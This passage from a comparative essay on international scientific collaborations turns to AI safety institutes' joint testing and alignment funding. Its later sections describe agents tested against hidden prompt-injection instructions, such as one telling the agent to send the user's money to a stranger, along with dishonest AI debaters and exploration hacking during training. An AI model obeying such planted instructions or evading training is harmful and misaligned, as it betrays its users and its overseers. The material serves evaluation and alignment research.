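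Bigot took over in March 2015, having accepted the job on condition that he had authority over the whole project. In an interview that month with ITER (2015), he said he could now decide technical and financial matters for all of it, and that he regarded the domestic agencies as departments of ITER. The agencies kept their separate legal status, but their heads joined him on an executive project board that met at least once a month. If one of them disagreed with him about a change, the council would have to settle the dispute within a short, fixed period. Teams of 20 to 50 people from the centre and the agencies took over problems that involved both, and staff could move temporarily between them.

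The council also created a reserve fund that Bigot could spend without asking it first, so necessary changes no longer had to wait for the members to agree on who was at fault. Physics Today reported that the fund would be "several percent" of the cost of the components, though Bigot thought a project like ITER needed about 20 percent. Some of his other reforms were very basic. On a video call he held with the agencies in China, India, Japan and South Korea, colleagues saw one another's faces for the first time, eight years after the treaty came into force.

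Bigot could not undo the original division of labour because he thought it was too late and too expensive to change how companies were making the vessel. However, two of Europe's sectors went to South Korea in 2016, and South Korea has since delivered all four of its sectors (World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*).

### ITER's vessel and magnets

The worst failure at a join came to light seven years after the reforms. In May 2022 engineers lowered the first section of the reactor into its pit. It consisted of one vessel sector, two magnets and a thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. By September they knew that the shield's cooling pipes were cracking. The edges of the first three vessel sectors were also too misshapen for the automatic welding tools to join. ITER took the section out again, dismantled it and spent about three years on repairs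 (Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*).

The evidence mostly suggests that the division between Europe and South Korea was not to blame. The manufacturers built each sector from four segments. In the slides for the same work, Noh (2025) traces the fault to machining the edges before welding the segments together, without allowing for steel shrinking as a weld cools. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* reports that all nine sectors had the problem to some degree, because both sets of manufacturers used the same welding techniques. The first three sectors to arrive all came from South Korea, and even these differed widely. Two needed about 24 kilograms of metal each to fill the hollows in their edges, and the other needed about 400. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* attributes the cracks mainly to a different cause, a design weakness that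 trapped traces of chlorine beside the pipes.

A single contractor could therefore have made the same mistakes. Dividing the work may still have made the mistakes more expensive, because the organisation that had to weld the sectors together did not run the workshops that made them. ITER would probably have found the fault years earlier if someone had tried joining the edges of two finished sectors before manufacturers were far along with the rest.

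ITER's magnets were just as hard to make, but dividing the work among members succeeded. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium-tin wire that the strongest magnets need. Nine suppliers in six of the seven members made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, according to Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*. Other companies made the wire into cable, which manufacturers on three continents then wound into coils. Japan made nine of the large D-shaped coils and gave each of its two suppliers the whole production process, while Europe made ten and split the process among three suppliers, one for each phase.

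Manufacturers finished all of ITER's magnets in 2025, after about 17 years. They had worked to a common specification, and many laboratories had tested what they made. Engineers could cool a sample of conductor, run a current through it in a strong magnetic field and see whether it stayed superconducting, long before anyone wound it into a coil. This success is still provisional because the coils have not yet all run together in the reactor.

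Assembly has been faster since the repairs. Barabaschi, the current director-general, reports that preparing and installing a section took 18 months in 2021 and about seven in 2025. The fifth vessel sector went into the pit in May 2026, according to US ITER's *Project Update*.

### The Human Genome Project's regions and checks

The genome centres had an easier task to divide, because DNA is a long text and a centre can read chromosome 5 without knowing anything about chromosome 16. They started by cutting the DNA into overlapping fragments of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 letters, copying these in bacteria and working out their order. Each centre then took the fragments covering its region, broke each one into much smaller pieces, read the pieces by machine and reassembled them with software. The end of one fragment had to match the beginning of the next, apart from natural variation between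 people, so two centres that met in the middle of a chromosome could check the join by comparing the letters they had both read.

Many centres in the Human Genome Project took whole chromosomes. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge was responsible for about a third of the genome, including chromosomes 1, 6 and 20. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute took 5, 16 and 19, the French centre Genoscope took 14, and Japanese and German centres shared 21. Chinese scientists joined late and took about 1 percent of the genome, near one end of chromosome 3. At meetings in Bermuda from 1996, the centres agreed how to declare which regions they planned to sequence, to avoid duplicating work by accident.

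Five centres produced most of the Human Genome Project's draft sequence. The US National Institutes of Health funded pilot projects at six institutions in 1996, then in 1999 concentrated its money for large-scale sequencing on three: Washington University in St Louis, the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts and Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. By then a commercial competitor had made speed more urgent. These three centres became known as the G5, along with the Sanger Centre and the Joint Genome Institute. Large centres could automate more of the process and run their machines day and night. The five directors could also settle problems on their regular telephone call, which would have been harder with twenty.

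The Human Genome Project's centres accepted at most one error in 10,000 letters of finished sequence. Most of them used software that estimated the chance P that each letter was wrong and turned it into a score, Q = −10 log₁₀ P. A score of 20 means a one in 100 chance of an error, and 40 means one in 10,000. Funders could use these scores to compare work from different laboratories, as long as the estimates were accurate and the software had assembled the pieces of sequence correctly.

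The centres checked their sequences in several ways. One was to use an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, so that the assembled sequence of a fragment could be used to predict the lengths of the pieces. If the measured lengths differed from the prediction, the centre had probably assembled the fragment wrongly. In exercises organised by the NIH, centres also gave the raw data behind their finished sequence to other centres, which reassembled it and looked for mistakes. Schmutz and colleagues later examined finished work from all the major centres, using laboratory experiments and computer analysis (*Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, 2004). The consortium put the final error rate at about one in 100,000 letters, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed.

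A separate group put the regions of the genome together. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote the program that assembled the public draft in 2000. The centres did not have to negotiate how to join each region, because they had agreed on the map beforehand and anyone could examine the result.

The standard was less useful for detecting sequence that a centre had read correctly but assigned to the wrong part of a chromosome. This could happen because about 5 percent of the genome consists of long stretches that occur almost identically in more than one location. Many of the gaps and mistakes in the finished sequence were in these regions.

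### The IPCC's working groups and reviewers

The IPCC divides its work by subject. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its effects and how people can adapt, and Working Group III how to reduce emissions. Each group has two co-chairs, normally one from a developed and one from a developing country. Each also has a technical support unit, a small office that organises meetings, keeps the drafts in order and passes comments to the right authors. A member government usually pays for the unit, often the government of one of the co-chairs.

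An IPCC support unit is vulnerable when it depends heavily on one country. Working Group III divided its authors' work among many countries, but its support unit relied heavily on the United States. One of the group's co-chairs was NASA's chief scientist, and a NASA contract provided staff for the unit. In February 2025 NASA ended that contract, and the US government kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou.

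Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report before anyone writes it. They and observer organisations then nominate authors. The elected scientists who lead each working group choose among the nominees, looking first for expertise but also for a mix of regions, sexes and levels of experience. For the sixth assessment they chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. In each chapter, coordinating lead authors are responsible for the whole text, lead authors write sections, and review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with comments.

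Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. Experts and governments review the second draft, together with a draft of the summary for policymakers. Governments comment once more on the summary before they meet to approve it. Authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. Working Group I's 2021 report had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and received more than 78,000 comments.

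A mistake can get past even this many readers. In 2007 Working Group II reported that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. The claim was based on a report by the conservation organisation WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors did not respond adequately. Working Group I had its own glacier experts, and one of them, Georg Kaser, later said that he had warned of the error in 2006.

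The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. It thought the process had worked well overall, but that review editors needed to use their authority more firmly and that authors, who had received about 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment, should concentrate on the most important ones. It also found that the working groups described uncertainty in different ways, so readers could not simply compare "high confidence" in one volume with a probability in another. Some of Working Group II's confident statements were too vague to test. The IPCC responded with common guidance on uncertainty and a procedure for correcting errors. It also set up an executive committee, which includes the working groups' co-chairs, to deal with problems between full meetings. ITER adopted much the same remedy four years later.

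### A general rule and the cases against it

| Project | What each partner takes | How others check it | Who deals with the joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's accelerators | Contracts for parts to CERN's design | CERN tests parts on delivery | CERN's management |
| ATLAS | Detector parts listed in a memorandum | Design reviews, common tests, a shared beam test | Technical coordinator and negotiation |
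| ITER | Components made through domestic agencies | Factory and delivery tests | Unclear before 2015, then the director-general and project board |
| Human Genome Project | Chromosomes or regions | Overlaps, rechecks by other centres | Common map and central assembly |
| IPCC | Subjects and chapters | Open review by experts and governments | Co-chairs, review editors and, since 2011, an executive committee |

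These projects suggest that partners can divide a task successfully when its parts are separable, outsiders can check the quality of each part, and someone has authority over how the parts fit together. The genome project fits this pattern best, and ITER before 2015 is the clearest example of the problems that arise when no one has that authority. But four projects are a small sample, and several episodes within them do not fit the pattern.

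ATLAS worked even though its leaders could not give orders to most of the people building it. Persuasion was enough because its physicists wanted the same data and none of them could get it alone. ITER's members also wanted one machine to work, but the companies making it had contracts for separate parts, and the agencies had national budgets to defend. Still, most of ITER's magnet production was under way before Bigot received his new powers. A stable specification and a decisive test seem to have left the members with less to argue about.

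Checks on individual parts can also fail. In 2007 a magnet for the LHC broke during a pressure test in the tunnel. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, had built it as part of the US contribution, and its engineers had not allowed for a lengthwise force that would act on the magnet once it was connected to its neighbours. Nobody caught this in four engineering reviews. The IPCC's reviewers noticed the glacier claim, but nobody made the authors correct it.

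CERN provides the strongest evidence against relying on authority. In September 2008, nine days after the LHC first circulated a beam, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. Tonnes of helium escaped, 53 magnets had to be removed from the tunnel for repair or replacement, and the machine took more than a year to restart. CERN controlled the design, contracts and installation and had tested each magnet individually, but it had no adequate test for the quality of the connections between them.

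A director's authority therefore helps most when a repair will cost one partner money, as in ITER's long arguments over design changes. But even a director with full powers needs a way to detect faults such as a shrunken weld or a poor connection. Physicists tested a slice of ATLAS in a particle beam in 2004, while they could still make changes, whereas ITER's engineers discovered the defective edges on their vacuum vessel sectors after three sectors had arrived.

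## Whether model testing and alignment research can be divided

Testing a language model looks about as easy to divide as reading DNA. Each institute can run its tasks independently, and another can repeat them to check the scores. The Network has tried this in three joint testing exercises, where small choices, such as how much a model may write before the software cuts it off, caused much of the trouble. Governments have divided alignment research more loosely, by paying into a British-led fund that gives grants to outside researchers.

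### The first two exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to discover anything about Llama. One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples first, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Even so, Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the American institute.

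The teams exchanged code and output logs to find out why. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams' programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent after the teams fixed these differences.

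They also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. The model scored 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had spent longer improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. The American and British margins of error were under half a point, so chance cannot explain the nine-point gap between their scores. The American score is probably closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get.

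The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, was much larger. Britain led tests of cyber skills, and Singapore and Japan led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy and crime. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran the multilingual tests and used another AI model to grade the answers. Each member's experts then checked the grades in languages they knew.

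*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. When human reviewers read the answers, they found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute without Telugu speakers could easily have published the wrong result.

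The cyber tests went more smoothly than the 2024 exercise. Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the British institute's Inspect toolkit to run the tests and read the logs. The British institute could therefore run each of the 13,000 prompts in a French benchmark ten times, and colleagues elsewhere could analyse the output without having to work out how it had been produced.

### Fraud and leaked data

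In its third exercise, in 2025, the Network tested agents. These are harder to grade than chatbots because an agent can do something harmful on the way to a harmless answer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all of the Network's members except the United States. The cyber tests nevertheless used code that the American institute had written.

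Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, which imitated actions such as searching a website. Members translated the English originals into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones.

In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the whole job. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky. For example, an agent might be asked to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. It passed if it left that tweet out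 or asked the user what to do.

The agents did badly. Model A, a larger closed-weight model, passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were about 99 percent. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

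Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people graded it separately. The larger judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23 to 41 percent. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23 and 28 percent. The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for complying, but a judge sometimes passed it because it had not finished the task. In Mandarin, though, both judges were stricter than the people.

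Institutes therefore still need human graders who know the language. But each institute mostly graded its own languages, so a strict grader in one country can make a model look unsafe. Some graders marked unclear cases as a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked them "not applicable". Seah and colleagues divided passes by all tasks to get the pass rate, so a grader who often chose "not applicable" would have lowered the score. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English grades. A second team could also check a sample in other languages, if the members can find enough speakers.

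Translation caused a smaller version of ITER's problem with parts that didn't fit together. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to look it up, the tool could fail. Canada's translators left the names of tools in English for the Farsi version, while Singapore's Hindi translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which is more familiar to Indians. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the Hindi and Farsi versions slightly different tests.

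Some of the tool failures made a model look safer. The Canadian team found that both models, especially Model B, did better in Farsi than in English on innocent requests, even those containing a hidden attack. Many more tools failed in Farsi, and the agents often completed only part of a harmful task, so the researchers suspected that the models were worse at following the attacker's Farsi instructions. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, though someone who had seen only the pass rates might have concluded the opposite.

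### Cybersecurity

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests on two open models, E and F. They used two benchmarks made up of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 mostly easier ones. The three institutes first ran a baseline with identical settings and ten attempts at each puzzle. They then varied the settings one at a time, and colleagues in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. This was a sensible way to divide the work because each institute's results could be compared with the shared baseline.

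The choice of benchmark affected success rates more than any setting. Model E succeeded in about 68 percent of attempts on Intercode but about 10 percent on Cybench. Model F succeeded in about 57 and 8 percent, respectively. Taking away one of an agent's tools made little difference overall, because the agent usually found another way to run the same commands.

Doubling the agents' limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) also produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the limit in about four-fifths of its failed Cybench attempts, but often because it kept repeating a plan that had already failed. Model F was more likely to give up. Seah and colleagues warn that a stronger model might use the extra tokens better, so 2.5 million should not be treated as a standard limit.

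They also contradict themselves about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The main analysis found that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed, but the list of key findings and the British institute's summary swap the two models. The detailed figures support the main analysis, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures. The slip is small, but an institute that relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model. Because the models are anonymous, an outsider cannot rerun the test to check which version is right.

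Faults in the test environment were more serious. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". The agents could still have solved the puzzles in other ways, so these faults do not explain every failure. Another institute could have found some of these faults by trying the puzzles before the main run, much as the genome centres rechecked one another's sequence.

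### How much 156 tasks can show

A different set of 156 tasks on fraud and leaked data would have produced somewhat different scores. If the tasks were a random sample of all the situations that matter, the standard error of a pass rate p measured on n tasks would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For Model A, this is √(0.46 × 0.54/156), or about 0.04. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8 percentage points, so a score of 46 percent is compatible with a true pass rate between 38 and 54 percent.

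The margin of error is wider for a comparison between two languages, because both scores are uncertain. It would be about 11 points if each language were tested on a separate sample of tasks. Model A scored 57 percent in English, 51 percent in French and 47 percent in Farsi, so the 6-point gap between English and French and the 10-point gap between English and Farsi would both be too small to rule out chance.

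The tasks were translations of one another, so an analyst can make the comparison more precise by setting aside those that had the same result in both languages. If the results differed on a fifth of the tasks, the margin of error for the gap between the languages would be about 7 points, and if they differed on two-fifths, about 10. Model A's ten-point gap between English and Farsi might therefore be real, whereas the six-point gap between English and French is harder to distinguish from chance. The institutes would need to compare results task by task to find out. Smaller gaps mean very little. Hindi was three points behind English when averaged over both models, a difference of about five tasks per model.

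However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole spread of scores. If Model A were equally safe in all nine languages, its highest and lowest scores would typically be no more than about 12 points apart, but they were 24 apart. Something other than the choice of tasks must have varied between languages. It could have been the model's behaviour, the quality of the translations or the strictness of the graders, and the formula cannot be used to determine which.

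The agents' randomness is a further source of error, because Singapore ran each task only once for each model and language. The cyber tests suggest that a few more runs would help, since the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But repeating a task gives a better estimate only of how the model does on that task, not of how it would do on tasks the institutes have not written.

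### Translated tasks and new tasks

Pooling translated tasks has a similar weakness, because results for the same task are probably correlated across languages. If a simulated website is unconvincing in English, it is probably unconvincing in Korean too, and an agent that recognises a scam in one language will often recognise it in the others. Nine languages with 156 tasks each give 1,404 results. If these were independent, the margin of error on Model A's average would shrink from 8 points to less than 3, but with correlated results it would shrink less.

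Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent tasks the results are equivalent to. For n tasks, each in m languages, the estimate is nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results for different versions of the same task. The correlation is 0 when the result in one language does not help predict the result in another, and 1 when every version of a task gives the same result.

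| Correlation between versions | Equivalent number of independent tasks | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,404 | 2.6 points |
| 0.25 | 468 | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 281 | 5.8 points |
| 0.75 | 201 | 6.9 points |
| 1 | 156 | 7.8 points |

The table assumes a pass rate of 46 percent and the same correlation between every pair of languages. The real correlation is unlikely to be close to zero, since Singapore's analysts saw nearly identical reasoning in Hindi and English on some tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, testing in any number of languages would provide no more information than 312 independent tasks.

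If each of nine institutes wrote its own 156 tasks, the margin of error would be close to 2.6 points, provided all the tasks were meant to measure the same thing. New tasks would also be less likely to share the same flaws. But writing a good task takes longer than translating one, and translations are better for testing whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Kiswahili. The Network could translate a common set into every language for comparisons and use new tasks from each member for the overall estimate. Kenya has started with ten tasks, which alone would give a margin of roughly 30 points.

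The members would also have to decide what to average. The French team thought a single pass rate was very hard to interpret, because refusing a criminal and completing an innocent errand are different achievements. They recommended a separate score for each type of situation. This makes sense, but it divides the 156 tasks into smaller groups, so the testing would need still more tasks.

### The July 2026 guidance

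*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses several of these problems for independent evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It recommends that they write down why they are testing a model and exactly what ability they want to measure, then read some of the questions to check that the benchmark measures that ability.

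The guidance has a good answer to the disagreement over SQuAD. Evaluators comparing models should always grade the answers the same way, but they may give models different instructions to find the most each one can do. An institute should record what it changed and why, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

Evaluators also need to avoid tuning their instructions on the questions used for the final score, since this makes a model look better than it is. The guidance suggests trying the instructions on two to five questions, tuning them on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final test. With 156 tasks, this would leave between 31 and 47 for the published score, and the margin of error would grow to between 14 and 18 percentage points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the guidance says the number of tuning questions matters more than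 their share. Still, institutes that want both careful tuning and precise scores will need many more tasks than they had in 2025.

Evaluators should keep full logs and record the version of the model, the company serving it, the settings and the exact version of the test code. If the three institutes had kept these records in a common format in 2024, they could have traced their GSM8K problem more quickly. Under the guidance, evaluators should also report a margin of error with every result and have people check a representative sample of an automated judge's grades.

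It leaves out much of what the institutes most need to know. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, the design of new tests, agents, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Many of its recommendations still apply to agents, and it refers readers to NIST and METR for the rest. But two institutes could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

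### The Alignment Project

Alignment research has no equivalent of a list of 156 tasks, so someone must first decide what the problems are. For the Alignment Project, the British institute wrote a list of research questions and invited outsiders to propose ways of answering them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, including up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million.

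The fund has public money from three of the Network's ten members. Its supporters include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, two British research funders, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable funders, including Schmidt Sciences, also contribute. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

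More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average would be about £450,000 each, including some computing time.

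The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection. Reviewers first assessed a short proposal for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full application. This seems a good way to bring in mathematicians and economists who have never worked on alignment, because they get advice before the final decision but their adviser does not make it.

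Under the same guidance, each funder can score applications by its own criteria, so contributors can have some influence over what gets funded. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that experts had already reviewed. Roles also overlap in such a small field. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received one of the grants, and Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board.

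Canada's contribution shows how a government can join a common fund and still spend its money at home. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects, all at Canadian universities, that each receive $165,000 for one year and might be funded for a second. One, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about failures so rare that ordinary tests will miss them. Even if a model passed all 156 of the Network's tasks, its true failure rate could still be almost 2 percent, which is far too high for an agent that handles millions of bank accounts.

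In February the British government said the fund would open a second round in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who needs five years for a difficult proof cannot rely on a fund that may run only once. CERN's physicists could plan detectors more than a decade ahead because their laboratory had a permanent budget.

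### Problems that suit separate grants

The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute thinks researchers can work on most of the open problems on its list without waiting for the others to be solved. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes these problems as "parallelizable and modular". The team starts from an argument that a training method, such as debate, would produce a safe system, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify. It then tries to turn each gap into a question that a specialist could answer without knowing the whole argument.

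One of these gaps is in debate. A dishonest AI system can quickly produce a long, tangled argument with a hidden mistake, and an honest opponent may need an impractical amount of time to find it. A complexity theorist could look for new debate rules that remove the dishonest system's advantage. This work requires no frontier model and little computing power, and mathematicians anywhere can check any resulting proof.

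Another gap is that the people who judge a debate may be consistently wrong about certain subjects. The team wants rules that still work, or at least indicate uncertainty, when the judges are wrong about an unknown fraction of questions. Theorists can work on the rules while psychologists run experiments on which mistakes people make. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by discipline for this reason, roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical.

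OpenAI agrees that much of this work suits researchers outside AI companies. It says companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and that the field needs ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. The projects may share a weakness, as translated tasks can. If all 60 assume that a debate's judges make only random mistakes, they may all fail together, so a fund should support some approaches that rest on quite different assumptions.

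A fund also needs someone to combine the results. A proof may rely on an assumption that doesn't hold for real models, and a new set of rules for debate can make earlier experiments irrelevant. The arguments for debate usually conclude that a system will be right almost all of the time. That may be good enough if the remaining mistakes are random, but a capable and dishonest system might choose to make them when they do the most damage. Someone has to notice that a theorist's "almost all" is not good enough for an engineer who wants to use the system to run a power grid. The British team's outline of the whole argument helps with this, as a common map helped the genome centres, but the outline will probably change as the research proceeds.

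### Problems that need more than a grant

Some alignment questions are about what happens inside a frontier developer. One is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain actions during training so that the training cannot reinforce them. A university group can deliberately teach a small model to do this and test ways of detecting it. It is much harder to find out whether a company's most advanced model has started doing it unprompted, because researchers would need to follow the model's training, and companies control access to that. The AI Security Institute has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement, but most of the fund's grant holders have no such arrangement.

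Open-weight models are a partial substitute for closed ones. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on them (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can look inside these models, retrain them and let others repeat the work, and on cyber skills the best are only months behind closed models. They are good enough for many studies of how a problem arises or how to detect it, but researchers cannot use them to learn what a company's training has done to a model it has not released.

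Computing power also limits what separate grants can do. The fund's £5 million of credits comes to about £83,000 per project if divided equally, which will pay for many small experiments but not for training a large model. One funded project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. If the method works on small models, someone will have to try it on much bigger ones. It would then make more sense for several funders to pay for one large experiment together than for each to pay for another small one.

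Other projects need one close team, even if the computing is affordable. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. If two institutes built one part each, every time one retrained its part, the other would have to check whether its own still worked. The parts might also learn to agree with each other instead of finding mistakes. People who share an office and a code base can deal with these problems every day. Other institutes would be more useful testing finished versions and trying to make them fail.

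Some experiments have to be divided between teams because one team must not know what the other did. The British alignment team proposes that one group train a model to have bad goals, and that a second group, without knowing how the model was trained, try to correct it with the alignment method under test. The experimenters then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. Two national institutes could take these roles using an open-weight model. Their separate staff and computers usually hinder joint work, but here they would make it easier to keep the training secret until the experiment ends.

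## What the four projects shared, and what institutes can share

In most joint work, partners need to see each other's results to check them or build on them, though two teams running a blind experiment have to keep secrets from each other. The genome centres put their data online almost at once, while CERN's physicists keep theirs private for years. ITER's members license inventions to one another, and the IPCC works mainly from what scientists have already published.

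### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University proposed that the large centres release their data automatically, preferably every day. A centre would post any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters on its own website and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. These proposals became the Bermuda Principles, usually summarised as release within 24 hours, whereas the previous American rule had allowed six months.

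*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to research on a nematode worm. Sulston and Waterston had shared data quickly with other worm biologists because this exposed errors and kept laboratories from repeating each other's work. The main worm laboratories also didn't use the data until others could. Human geneticists needed similar reassurance, because a large centre could otherwise have searched its own sequence for disease genes before its rivals saw it.

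Another reason to make sequences public was that companies were applying for patents on fragments of genes whose function they did not know. Once a sequence was public, it was much harder for anyone to claim it as a new invention. Supporters also argued that the centres were receiving enormous sums to provide a public service.

Some scientists thought daily release was careless. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data, but said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, then at a non-profit sequencing institute, objected in *Science* to imposing nightly release on every laboratory. One delegate in Bermuda said many colleagues disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis". The Sanger Centre responded by marking its early data as incomplete and possibly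 wrong.

Governments objected to daily release for commercial reasons. American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publication, but many other countries had no such grace period, so under daily release a German inventor could lose a patent that an American would still get. In Germany, scientists could keep their data confidential for up to six months, and a group of drug companies then had three months of privileged access. The rules of Japan's funding agency could delay the release of finished sequence by about six months.

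The funders enforced the Principles mainly with money. The Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. The NIH could not forbid patents, because American law let grant holders own their inventions, but it warned that it would monitor patenting. In March 1997 American officials wrote to the German research ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, a leading German sequencer, also threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its human sequencing centres. Japan received a milder warning that year and allowed its lead sequencer to comply, without formally changing its rules.

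The centres also tied future work to data release. From 1997, each could reserve new regions of the genome only up to about three times the amount it had released the year before, so a centre that withheld data could reserve less. Even so, some centres were still releasing data only quarterly in 1997 because of technical problems, and few released it daily. Maxson Jones and colleagues consider rapid release before publication a more essential result than the daily deadline. The daily release rule seems to have worked despite patchy compliance because everyone could see who was behind and the funders were willing to act.

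### The genes that Celera sequenced first

Celera Genomics, the company that raced the public project, restricted its data in a way that let economists estimate the harm such restrictions do. When it published its draft genome in 2001, anyone could view the data and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Celera lost this control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in the draft. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that had spent time under these terms, about 6 percent of those known.

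Williams first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. These gaps amount to about 1,400 papers and 40 tests. However, the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. When Williams adjusted for each gene's location and earlier publications on it, the gap in papers shrank by roughly two-thirds.

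She then followed the same genes over time and found that scientists published more about a gene once it was free of Celera's terms. She also compared Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003. The two groups had looked about equally promising beforehand, but scientists continued to know less about the genes freed later. This pattern is consistent with an extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of a year of research.

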